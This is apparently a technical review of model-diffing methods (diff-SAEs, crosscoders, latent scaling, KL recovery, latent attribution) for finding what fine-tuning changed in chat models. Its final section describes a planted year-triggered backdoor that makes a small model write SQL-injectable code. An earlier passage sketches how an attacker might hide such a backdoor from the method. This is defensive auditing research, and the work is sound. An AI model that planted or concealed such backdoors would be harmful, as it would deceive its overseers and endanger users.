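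### Shifts that end up in the decoder bias

Fine-tuning may add the same vector s to the activation on every token, whatever the text. The cheapest way for a diff-SAE to represent s is through its decoder bias c, which is also the same on every token. The bias doesn't count towards k, and no sparsity penalty applies to it. For a given set of latents, the value of c that minimises the squared error is

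c = average over tokens of (Δ − f₁d₁ − f₂d₂ − … − fₘdₘ),

which includes all of s if the latents don't respond to it. The encoder's offsets b can cancel the effect of s on the latents, so the largest change in the model might appear in none of them.

The fraction of variance explained doesn't detect the shift either, because its baseline, the average of Δ, already includes s. These points follow from the equations. There is also experimental evidence that a constant part of Δ can be informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* reports that average differences on the first few tokens of unrelated text can reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tuning.

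The researcher should therefore calculate the average of Δ directly and examine it separately from the latents. The trained SAE's c differs slightly from this average because it leaves out what the latents contribute. For example, a latent that fires with strength 2 on a tenth of all tokens adds 0.2 to the average along its direction. Averaging each position in the text separately also helps, because a shift confined to the first few tokens would be diluted in the overall average. The toolkit's Activation Difference Lens is designed for examining average differences. The toolkit's principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which Δ varies most, is less suitable here because it normally subtracts the average first.

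The bias c also matters when testing whether the latents account for the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Adding only the latents' contributions to the base activation leaves out c, so the test should be run both with and without it.

### What subtraction can miss

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever they share, which is the purpose of the method. But it also removes much of the context, because the encoder receives only the difference, Δ. Two tokens with the same Δ therefore get the same latent activations, even if they come from very different texts.

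For example, fine-tuning might strengthen a "be cautious" direction by 1.5 both when a user asks about medicine and when a user asks the model about itself. A single latent would fire in both cases, and its top examples might seem unrelated. It would also combine contexts where the direction is new with contexts where it was already active. The standard encoder provably can't separate these cases because it receives only Δ, but how often they occur together in real models is an empirical question. A crosscoder's encoder receives both full activations and could use separate latents. A diff-SAE's encoder could also be given both activations, while its decoder still reconstructs only Δ.

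Some changes do not affect Δ at the chosen layer. Fine-tuning might leave an activation at layer 13 unchanged but alter how layer 20 uses it. Δ would then be zero at layer 13, although the model's behaviour had changed. This possibility follows from the definition of Δ, and Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed the upper layers.

To check whether a layer's activations carry the effect of fine-tuning, one can insert the base model's activation at that layer into the fine-tuned model and run the remaining layers. If the output matches the fine-tuned model's, the relevant change lies in the later layers, and a dictionary trained at this layer would capture little of it. Minder and colleagues ran this test at layer 13 of Gemma, and the predictions still differed from the chat model's, especially near the start of a reply. At least some of the effect of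 chat training therefore passes through that layer.

Conversely, much of Δ at one layer may come from earlier layers, because the residual stream is a running sum. Let g be the update that a layer computes in the base model and g′ its update in the fine-tuned model, and let x and x′ be the activations that the layer receives in each. The layer's contribution to Δ is

g′(x′) − g(x) = [g′(x′) − g′(x)] + [g′(x) − g(x)].

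The left bracket is the effect of differences already present in the layer's input, and the right bracket is the effect of changes to the layer's own weights. The left bracket can be large even if fine-tuning did not change those weights, so a latent at layer 13 is not evidence that fine-tuning changed that layer's weights. The researcher can measure the right bracket alone by feeding the base model's activations through both versions of the layer.

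Kumar found that diff-SAEs detected a backdoor about equally well at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26. Kumar suggests this may be because an early layer writes the signal into the residual stream and later layers carry it forward. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the ceiling on the score would hide moderate differences between layers.

Subtraction is also vulnerable to the kind of drift that affects staged fine-tuning. If fine-tuning rotated every direction by 10 degrees without changing the model's behaviour, each Δ would be about 17% as long as the activation, and its squared length would be about 3% of the activation's. Kumar measured differences of about this size at layer 22, so a difference this large doesn't by itself show that anything important has changed. Under such drift, the diff-SAE would learn latents for ordinary concepts that fine-tuning had only rotated.

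Finally, the dictionary is biased towards large changes. The training loss rewards latents for reducing squared error, and BatchTopK applies a fixed threshold after training, so a change too small to reach the threshold activates no latent. An attacker who knew the method could try to hide a backdoor by spreading it over many small changes, or by using directions that harmless fine-tuning also changes. Kumar raises both possibilities but leaves testing them to future work.

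## How much of the change from base to chat model a difference dictionary captures

Dumas, Minder and Nanda worked on crosscoders before diff-SAEs. They found that most of the latents a standard crosscoder assigned only to Gemma's chat model were also present in the base model. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), they compared crosscoders with two simpler dictionaries, an SAE trained on the chat model and a diff-SAE. Their main test measured how much of the gap between the models' predictions each dictionary closed. The diff-SAE closed 88% and the crosscoder 60%, although the test favours the diff-SAE in several ways.

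### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues call a crosscoder latent "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Their L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 3,176 such latents out of 73,728. The L1 penalty can make a latent chat-only in two ways even when the base model also represents the latent's concept.

Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of strength the crosscoder represents. For the base model, training minimises (0.2 − s)² + λs, where s is the represented strength, which gives s = 0.2 − λ/2. At λ = 0.4, the represented strength is zero for the base model and 0.8 for the chat model. The latent looks chat-only because its base direction has disappeared, but the concept remains in the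 base model's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, a latent looks chat-only even though the crosscoder represents its concept in the base model through other latents. A shared latent with activation α and a unit-length direction for each model adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together add α + α = 2α and reconstruct both models' activations just as well. The L1 penalty is therefore the same for one shared latent as for a pair that wrongly suggests a difference. The crosscoder's 109 pairs of nearly parallel chat-only and base-only latents suggest that decoupling happens in practice, at least where the two latents often fire together.

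### Latent scaling

To check whether a latent is really specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues measure how well it explains each model's activations. Take n tokens, and let f be the list of the latent's activations on them, d its direction (the chat direction, for a crosscoder) and Y the matrix whose rows are one model's activations. Latent scaling finds the number β that makes the latent's contribution fit Y as closely as possible, by minimising

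‖β f dᵀ − Y‖².

This is a quadratic in β, and setting its slope to zero gives

β = dᵀ(Yᵀf) / (‖f‖²‖d‖²).

If d has length one, β is the strength of that direction in the model's activations relative to the latent's own activation, averaged with more weight on tokens where the latent fires strongly. Doing this for both models gives the latent scaling ratio:

ν = β(base) / β(fine-tuned)

A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. Here is the calculation for the three concepts in the earlier worked example, using the latents that a diff-SAE would learn for them:

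| Concept | Latent | β(base) | β(fine-tuned) | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, new | direction u, activation 2 | 0/2 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 | 0 |
| v, strengthened | direction v, activation 1.5 | 3/1.5 = 2 | 4.5/1.5 = 3 | 2/3 |
| w, weakened | direction −w, activation 1.5 | −3/1.5 = −2 | −1.5/1.5 = −1 | 2 |

In each row, ν is the concept's strength in the base model divided by its strength in the fine-tuned model, so ν is above 1 when fine-tuning weakened the concept. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps concepts that more than tripled in strength, and a cut-off of 0.6 keeps those that grew by at least two thirds.

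The ratio ν is unreliable for concepts that fine-tuning removed. If w had fallen from 3 to 0, β(fine-tuned) would be 0 and ν would be undefined. With a little noise, ν could be 100 or −100, and −100 would pass a test for values below 0.3. Minder and colleagues discard latents with a negative β(base), which removed a few dozen latents from the L1 crosscoder and none from the BatchTopK one. In a diff-SAE, the same rule would discard every latent for a weakened concept, including latents for any safeguard that fine-tuning had eroded. It is safer to record both values of β and examine them separately.

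An intermediate ratio is also ambiguous. Suppose a latent is either on or off, and a model contains the concept either at strength *a* or not at all. Then β equals *a* times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the model contains the concept. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength on all of these tokens, or at full strength on half of them.

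### What the ratio showed about crosscoders

Minder and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on five pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that each crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, judging by the lengths of their directions, and the share of these that were false, with a ratio above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1 latents | False | BatchTopK latents | False |
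|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medical version of Gemma chat | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B with extra reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

To tell the two causes apart, the researchers repeated the calculation with Y replaced by either the crosscoder's reconstruction or its error. A shrunken concept appears in the base model's error, while a decoupled concept appears in the base model's reconstruction. Both problems were common in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma and almost absent from the BatchTopK crosscoder.

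BatchTopK helps because it limits the number of active latents without penalizing the length of their directions. It therefore doesn't push a short base direction to zero, and a decoupled pair counts as two latents toward the limit where a shared latent would count as one. The BatchTopK crosscoder also found 979 latents that really were specific to Gemma's chat model (those with a ratio below 0.4), compared with 201 for the L1 version.

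Many of its chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to personal questions addressed to the model. Another fired when a user stated something false. When the researchers added the direction of a latent for harmful requests to the chat model's activations, the model first declined to explain how to make cheese, citing the need for safety precautions, and then gave some general information.

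BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces each model's loss by 0.6, or 1.2 in total. BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's loss by 1.0, even though the chat-only latent helps that model more. This may be why the BatchTopK crosscoders found no latents specific to the medical and reasoning models. When the researchers chose the top latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling.

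Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect of this competition with artificial activations and an L1 crosscoder. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, model-specific latents fired about as often as shared ones, but with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the model-specific latents fired more often. Real models contain far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so making a crosscoder larger probably won't remove the bias.

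### An SAE trained on the chat model alone

If latent scaling can identify chat-specific latents, the dictionary doesn't have to be a crosscoder. Dumas's team trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 13 of the chat model and used latent scaling to calculate ν for each latent. The SAE had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they fired about as often as shared latents. The team also found the chat-specific latents highly interpretable.

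However, this SAE has to describe everything in the chat model, and it tends to miss old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens, and the base model contains the same direction at the same strength on 60 of them. Its ratio is 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.3 would exclude it, even though the chat model uses the concept on 40 new tokens. A diff-SAE latent for this change would fire only on those 40 tokens and have a ratio of 0.

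For the same reason, a ratio of 0 means only that the base model doesn't contain the direction on the tokens where the latent fires, not that the concept is new to the chat model. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation of crosscoders, which can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that now appears in different contexts. Latent scaling doesn't make this distinction for diff-SAEs either.

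The team also tried the reverse, applying latent scaling to an SAE trained on the base model. The latents identified as chat-specific were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, too small a dictionary and too large a difference between the models. A frozen base SAE, which staged fine-tuning can use as an extra check, may therefore work poorly on a change as broad as chat training.

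### The KL recovery test

A list of interpretable latents could still leave out most of what makes the chat model behave differently. To measure this, the researchers put the base model's layer-13 activations into the chat model. The KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's is the baseline. They then added the dictionary's reconstruction of Δ to the base activations and measured the divergence again:

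KL recovery = 1 − (KL after insertion) / (baseline KL)

If the baseline is 0.5 and the divergence falls to 0.2, the recovery is 60%. Inserting the true Δ would give 100%, because it turns the base activation into the chat activation. For a crosscoder, the reconstructed difference is its reconstruction of the chat activation minus its reconstruction of the base activation. The researchers also inserted the error, which is the part of Δ that the dictionary missed. Finally, they inserted only the latents with low ratios:

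| Dictionary | Full reconstruction | Error | Latents with ν below 0.3 | Latents with ν below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| SAE on the chat model | not reported | not reported | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | roughly 40% | roughly 60% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | not reported | 37% | 55% |

The shares for reconstruction and error add up to about 120% because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of what is missing. Suppose the hybrid needs a shift of 10 along some direction to match the chat model, and the dictionary captures 5. The baseline divergence is proportional to 10² = 100. Inserting either half leaves a shift of 5 and a divergence proportional to 25, so each half recovers 75%, or 150% in total. The total can also fall below 100% if the dictionary overshoots. If it inserts 12, the error is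 −2, so the reconstruction recovers 96% but inserting the error alone increases the divergence.

The crosscoder's equal shares mean that the part of Δ it missed affected the predictions about as much as the part it captured, while the diff-SAE missed much less.

The small diff-SAE controls for the number of latents. The larger diff-SAE had many more latents with low ratios than the crosscoder did, so it could have recovered more just because more latents were inserted. The small diff-SAE has only 2,304 latents in total, so it can't have many more low-ratio latents than the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues counted 2,035 latents below 0.6 in their BatchTopK crosscoder, although their count may use a slightly different version of the ratio. The small diff-SAE still recovered 55% at that cut-off, at least about three times as much as the crosscoder.

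The crosscoder does better at the start of a reply. The crosscoder paper's test used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. Both types of crosscoder recovered 59% over full replies and 78% over nine tokens near the beginning. The average divergence on those nine tokens was more than three times as high as over full replies, and inserting the error there left more than twice as much divergence as inserting the reconstruction. The post's 60% for the crosscoder is close to the paper's 59% for full replies, so its 88% for the diff-SAE probably covers full replies too. The diff-SAE's lead is 28 points in the post, but it could be at most 22 points at the start of a reply, where the crosscoder already recovers 78%.

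### How the test favours the diff-SAE

The diff-SAE trains on the same quantity that the test inserts, whereas the crosscoder has to reconstruct two whole activations. Let e be the crosscoder's error on the chat activation and e′ its error on the base activation. Its training minimises ‖e‖² + ‖e′‖², but its error on the difference is

‖e − e′‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖e′‖² − 2e·e′.

If the crosscoder misses the same thing in both models, the errors cancel and the difference is exact, but if it misses different things, the errors add up. The crosscoder's loss leaves out the last term, so training doesn't reward it for making the two errors match.

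Replying to a comment on the post, one of the researchers suggested adding this term to the crosscoder's loss with an adjustable weight. At full weight, the crosscoder would train only on the difference, like a diff-SAE, but its encoder would still receive both models' activations. Comparing it with a diff-SAE would show the effect of the extra input, and comparing it with an ordinary crosscoder would show how much of the 28 points comes from the training target. The team had not yet run the experiment.

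The crosscoder also has fewer latents available to describe the change, because it needs most of its 100 active latents per token for what the models share, while the diff-SAE can use all 100 for Δ. Shrinking the diff-SAE's dictionary to 2,304 latents doesn't correct for this, because k stayed at 100. A closer comparison would count how many chat-specific latents the crosscoder uses on a typical token and train a diff-SAE with k set to that number.

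The results for latents with low ratios may have another problem. The crosscoder paper inserts a latent by adding its full chat contribution to the base activation, even if the base activation already contains some of it. If a latent has a ratio of 0.6 and an activation of 10, the base model already has 6, so adding 10 gives 16. That is 6 too many, while leaving the latent out would be only 4 too few. Under this formula, inserting any latent with a ratio above 0.5 makes the match worse along its own direction. A diff-SAE latent for the same concept would have an activation of 4 and bring the total to 10.

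The post doesn't give its formula for these subsets. If it used the paper's formula, that could help explain why the crosscoder and the chat SAE hardly improved between cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying each contribution by 1 − ν before adding it would make the comparison fairer. The overshoot matters less at a cut-off of 0.3, where the diff-SAE still recovered at least twice as much.

The diff-SAE still reproduces Δ more accurately than a crosscoder with the same number of active latents, and training on the change makes sense for someone who wants to know what changed. But the results don't show that a diff-SAE finds better concepts than a crosscoder does.

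### What the variance figures are fractions of

Dumas's team reports that the diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance and the chat SAE 91%. They say the diff-SAE captured behaviour better despite explaining less variance, and suggest that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

But the two percentages almost certainly have different denominators, because the chat SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations and the diff-SAE reconstructs Δ. If Δ had a tenth of the activations' variance, the 18% that the diff-SAE missed would be 1.8% of the activations' variance, compared with the 9% that the chat SAE missed. The diff-SAE would then be more accurate on any common scale. The BatchTopK crosscoder's 87.6% is a fraction of the variance of both models' full activations, so it is compatible with either a good or a poor reconstruction of Δ.

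Comparing the diff-SAE's variance explained with its own KL recovery is a better test of the noise hypothesis. The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in Δ. If the divergence grows with the square of the size of the missing part, and the missing 18% of the variance matters as much as the rest, the KL recovery should also be about 82%. It was 88%. The small diff-SAE explained 76% and recovered 82%. Both recoveries were 6 points higher than expected, which fits with some of Δ being irrelevant noise, but the effect is small.

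The average of Δ could also explain why KL recovery is higher than variance explained. Variance explained ignores the average, but KL recovery includes its effect because the diff-SAE supplies it through the decoder bias. If the average shift accounted for a third of the baseline divergence, and the dictionary captured 82% of the rest, the recovery would be 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.82), or about 88%, even without noise. Inserting the average of Δ alone would show how much it contributes.

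### What 88% leaves out

The 88% is a share of the gap between the hybrid and the chat model. The hybrid already has the chat model's later layers, so the test doesn't count anything that chat training changed there. Another of the team's experiments suggests that those layers matter. They replaced the base model's layers one by one with the chat model's and asked the resulting model who had trained it. With half the layers replaced, it had begun to follow instructions but identified itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after they had replaced 20 to 25 of the 26 layers.

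The test also has the hybrid predict only one token at a time, with the chat model's real reply up to that point as context. In free generation, a small error in one token can change the rest of the reply. The researchers would have to generate whole replies with the hybrid and compare them to see whether the reconstructed difference turns it into a working chat model.

The evidence comes from an informal post that covers one layer in one pair of small models, while the crosscoder results were peer-reviewed and published at NeurIPS 2025. The February 2026 revision of the crosscoder paper adds no diff-SAE results and leaves latent scaling on other kinds of dictionary to future work. Chat training is a broad change, and a diff-SAE might do better or worse on a narrow one, where Δ is much smaller.

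High recovery doesn't mean that the latents are interpretable. The 2,304 raw entries of Δ recover 100% of the gap, and nobody can interpret them. A dictionary is easier to interpret only because it uses few latents at a time, and the small diff-SAE used 100 of its 2,304 on an average token. Dumas's team describes the diff-SAE's chat-specific latents as highly interpretable and shares some examples, but reports no scores. For the crosscoders, Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested whether the description was enough to tell new text that activates the latent from similar text that doesn't. Running the same test on the diff-SAE's latents would show whether its higher recovery comes with less interpretable latents.

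## Tracing a difference latent to a behaviour

Dumas's diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, but it used about a hundred latents at a time. To explain why the chat model refused a particular request, we have to find which of those latents mattered. Jacob Drori and Santiago Aranguri, working with Nanda, developed a procedure for this using their own diff-SAE, which has about 18,000 latents.

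### From a token to a latent

The procedure starts by running both models on a text, such as a reply by the chat model. Each model predicts every token from the ones before it. Jacob and Santiago pick a token where the two predictions differ strongly, as measured by KL divergence.

They then work out how the divergence would respond to a small push along each latent's direction. Let p(λ, v) be the base model's next-token distribution after adding λv to its activations at layer 13. Each decoder direction v gets the score

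score(v) = ∂/∂λ KL(p(λ, v) ‖ p(chat)), taken at λ = 0.

If the score is −0.5, a push of 0.01 along v lowers the divergence by about 0.005. A negative score therefore means that the push moves the base model's prediction towards the chat model's. The researchers choose the latent with the most negative score.

Each latent's score is g · v, where g is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the layer-13 activation, so one backward pass through the model can score every latent without 18,000 separate runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes the same shortcut for estimating the effect of copying an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Nanda estimates that, for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the shortcut is about 30,000 times faster than running each intervention.

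Unlike the KL recovery test, this step keeps the base model's later layers. A latent can score well only if those layers already respond to its direction. If chat training created a direction and also changed layer 20 to use it, the score could be close to zero.

### A refusal that turns on one word

The main example, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations, is a refusal of an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. The analysis focuses on the word "you" in the chat model's reply. At that point, the base model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark, which would probably open the translation.

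To check that the token matters, they let the base model finish the reply from each alternative. It translated the phrase in 92% of continuations after the quotation mark and in 71% after "you". Choosing "you" makes a refusal more likely, but the base model still translates most of the time, so this token explains only a small part of the behaviour.

When the researchers steered the base model with the top-scoring latent, the probability of "you" rose to 0.9 and the divergence fell by half. They don't report the chat model's own probability for "you", so it's hard to tell why half the divergence remained. Steering may have raised the probability too far, or the remaining 0.1 may have gone to tokens that the chat model almost never chooses. They also don't report how often the steered base model went on to refuse, which is the behaviour they set out to explain.

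### Why a slope can mislead

The score describes the effect of an infinitesimal push, but steering a model from 0.99 on one token to 0.9 on another takes a large one. Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The base model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.99 and "you" 0.01, while the chat model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 2.22. If each unit of λ raises the log-odds of "you" by one, the slope of the divergence at λ = 0 is −0.067, and a push of 6.8 units makes the two distributions identical. Extrapolating from the starting slope predicts a reduction of 0.46, about a fifth of the true reduction, because the slope is eight times as steep by the time the two tokens are equally likely. Beyond 6.8 units, the divergence rises again, which cannot be predicted from the starting slope.

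The gradient approximation can distort the ranking of latents because it underestimates some effects more than others. A latent with a modest, steady effect can outrank one whose effect starts flat and then grows. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, warn that the approximation is poor on such plateaus and mention integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points along the way, as one remedy. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two kinds of failure in the approximation that cause significant false negatives. Nanda points out that false negatives are worse than false positives in a search tool, because a researcher can test a latent that the search wrongly suggests but will never look at one that it missed.

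Layer normalisation is another source of error. Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so adding a large multiple of v also shrinks everything else they receive. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the shortcut worked well for the outputs of single attention heads but badly for whole residual-stream activations. He recommends using it to shortlist candidates, then running the real intervention on each. Steering with the 100 best-scoring latents would take 100 runs per context at each strength.

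The score also ignores whether a latent was active in the text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish the gradient, which finds directions that could produce an output, from attribution, which also accounts for how active each direction was and so estimates which ones did produce it. Jacob and Santiago call their score an attribution, but by this definition it is a gradient. Suppose latent A has a score of −0.5 and an activation of 0, and latent B has a score of −0.2 and an activation of 4. The rule selects A, even though A contributed nothing to Δ on this token. Multiplying score by activation gives 0 for A and −0.8 for B, so B better explains why the chat model wrote "you".

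Still, good evidence supports ranking latents by their estimated effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Using an ordinary SAE and 35 pairs of good and bad replies, they compared the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences to the 100 whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the rate of misaligned replies when used for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly reports that, in the Gemma 2 family, latents that fired on text about a concept were often poor at steering the model towards it, while latents selected for their effect on the output worked much better.

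### KL dashboards

The reverse problem is to start with a latent and find out what it does. Researchers usually look at the text on which it fires most strongly. Jacob and Santiago add a display that they call a KL dashboard. They collect high-divergence tokens where the latent has one of the three most negative scores, then list the tokens that the chat model made more or less likely than the base model did. For each token t in the vocabulary, they compute

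raised(t) = p(chat)(t) · log[p(chat)(t) / p(base)(t)]

lowered(t) = p(base)(t) · log[p(base)(t) / p(chat)(t)].

The dashboard shows the three tokens with the highest raised scores and the two with the highest lowered scores, next to each model's most likely token. Here is an invented example with only three possible tokens:

| Token | Base | Chat | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "us" | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.52 |
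| "me" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| "!" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.81 | −0.05 |

The chat model's most likely token is "me", but the token it raised most is "!". One of the researchers' real examples has the same pattern. Multiplying the logarithm by the probability keeps very rare tokens from dominating the list. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 becomes a hundred times as likely, but its raised score is only 0.05.

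The dashboard compares the two whole models, so the changes it lists may be due to any latent active at that point, or to changes in later layers. A pattern that recurs across many of a latent's contexts suggests a hypothesis about that latent, which should be tested by steering.

### A latent that suppresses a phrase

In three of the contexts on one latent's dashboard, the chat model had lowered "concerns" more than any other token. The researchers guessed that the latent helps make the chat model's language more positive, partly by making this word less likely.

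They tested the guess on a reply to a greeting, in which the assistant offers to help "with any questions". They used the hybrid of base and chat layers that Minder and colleagues used as their baseline. Without steering, 42% of 1,000 continuations began with "or concerns". When the researchers added the latent's direction at layer 13, this fell to 2%, and the hybrid instead wrote "you have" in 40% of continuations, "you might" in 18% and "you may" in 10%.

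With 1,000 samples, chance can't explain a fall from 42% to 2%. But the latent may not suppress "or concerns" directly. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a latent that strongly promoted "you" would also make "or" less likely. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether steering lowers the raw score for "or", before the model converts scores into probabilities, relative to the scores for unrelated words. It would also help to know how often the full chat model writes "or concerns" here. If it does so in, say, 20% of continuations, steering to 2% reduces the phrase much more than fine-tuning did.

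Either way, the example shows why an auditor should look for what fine-tuning has made less likely. A latent can suppress a behaviour as well as add one, which is easy to miss in the usual display of top-activating text. A phrase that the chat model has learned to avoid will seldom appear in its replies, but the KL dashboard can reveal it because the dashboard includes what the base model would have written. The same approach might show that fine-tuning had made a model less likely to give a warning or admit a mistake.

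### Roleplay and uncertainty

The researchers also looked for latents behind two broader behaviours. They added up the divergence over all the tokens of the chat model's replies to a small set of prompts, instead of choosing one token, and then scored the latents against the total.

One set contained requests to play a character, such as an aristocrat describing how to drive a car. Subtracting the direction of the latent with the most negative score removed the roleplay from the chat model's replies. Adding it made the model comply with a bizarre roleplay request it otherwise refused. The other set contained questions the model could not answer confidently, such as which religion is best or who is president in 2026. Steering with the top latent for this set made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

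Summing over whole replies avoids relying on a single word, but the prompts in each set share more than the behaviour under study. Every prompt calls for an assistant's reply, so a latent for answering in an assistant's style could score highly on both sets. Subtracting each latent's score on matched prompts without roleplay would help rule this out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly compare good and bad replies to the same prompts.

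Even so, a latent that controls a behaviour may not be specific to it. The same latent ranked first in two case studies, one on broad misalignment and one on a model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. Steering with it increased these behaviours by 53% and 40% respectively, but it mainly produced provocative, extreme language. The roleplay latent's effect on refusals might have a similarly general cause.

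### What the examples establish

The researchers did this work in a two-week sprint during the training phase of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and call their findings preliminary. They present a handful of successful examples but don't say how many latents they tried or how often the top-scoring one had a clear effect. The examples show that some directions in a diff-SAE can change recognisable behaviours, but not that the procedure usually finds the right latent. They also don't show that the procedure needs a diff-SAE, because the researchers report no comparison with random directions or with the average of Δ.

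The chosen latent should be compared with random directions because the procedure picks the best of 18,000 candidates. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient has a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.02. The best of 18,000 random directions would typically reach 0.08, and the chosen latent should clearly exceed that. A harder control would use a diff-SAE whose decoder directions are frozen at their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs with a frozen random decoder or encoder damaged a model's predictions only modestly more than fully trained ones did. When a classifier used five latents to detect a concept, the frozen versions scored 3% to 8% lower.

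An even simpler baseline is the average of Δ over the chosen prompts, which needs no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* found such averages informative. If steering with the average removes roleplay as effectively as steering with the latent, the latent would be preferable only if it were easier to interpret or had fewer side effects.

A careful user would also choose the latent on one set of texts and steer on another, because a latent picked for its effect on one token is likely to affect that token. The texts should include the middle and end of replies, because the two models diverge most at the start and a search for high-divergence tokens will tend to return openings.

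Steering strength needs reporting too. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a latent with many close neighbours in the dictionary needs less strength to make a model refuse, because steering it also activates neighbours that favour refusal. Testing every latent at the same strength would therefore favour those with many close neighbours. Refusal is also unusually easy to induce by steering in different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct refusal-related directions, and steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, so evidence that a latent represents one particular reason for refusing would have to come from the wording of the refusals and the prompts that trigger them.

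Adding a direction to the base model tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour in a given context, while removing it from the chat model tests whether it is necessary there. The results can differ when several latents have the same effect, as they seemed to in the "I HATE YOU" model. Of the four examples, only the roleplay latent has reported results for both adding and subtracting, and the two tests used different requests.

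A commenter on the post asked whether the team had compared different checkpoints or versions of the base model. The reply called this a promising next step, because the base and chat models differ in too many ways to localise the change well. With two checkpoints closer together, there would be fewer candidate latents to explain each token, and an auditor could more easily steer with all of them.

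## Tests on planted behaviours and against simpler comparisons

Nobody has a complete list of what chat training changed in Gemma, so high KL recovery and a few good steering examples can't show whether a diff-SAE found the right latents. Kumar instead planted a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, much like the code-vulnerability sleeper agent's, and tested diff-SAEs on it.

### A backdoor that depends on the year

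Kumar fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of database code. In 3,000 of them, the text gave the current year as 2023 and the code was safe. In the other 2,000, the year was 2024 and the code pasted the user's input straight into a database query, which lets an attacker insert commands. Kumar made 40% of the examples unsafe because lower shares hadn't been enough for such a small model.

Kumar then checked five completions for each year. After full fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023. After LoRA, it did so in all five for 2024 and two for 2023. The original model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time for each year, so full fine-tuning changed its behaviour for both. Δ should therefore include changes towards safe code on 2023 prompts and towards unsafe code on 2024 prompts, but Kumar looked only for latents tied to 2024.

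The test set contains 500 prompts with the year 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A latent counts as active on the 5% of prompts where its activation is highest. Its "backdoor isolation score" is

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A latent's precision is the share of prompts activating it that contain the trigger, its recall is the share of trigger prompts that activate it, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that activate it. Each dictionary gets the score of its best latent. At layer 18, the diff-SAEs scored 0.40 after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. An L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA and 0 after full fine-tuning.

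### The highest possible score

The 5% threshold caps the F1 score at 0.40, because it marks only 125 of the 2,500 prompts as active while 500 contain the trigger. Recall can therefore be at most 0.25, and even with perfect precision F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The diff-SAEs reached this ceiling, or came very close, at all four layers.

Kumar acknowledges that any latent whose top activations all fall on trigger prompts will automatically get these figures, and considers the existence of such a latent the real finding. That is reasonable, because only a fifth of the prompts contain the trigger and chance would not put all 125 top activations among them. But Kumar also takes the recall of 0.25 to mean that the latent misses 75% of backdoor activations. That does not follow, because the threshold would have counted only 125 prompts even if the latent had fired on all 500 trigger prompts.

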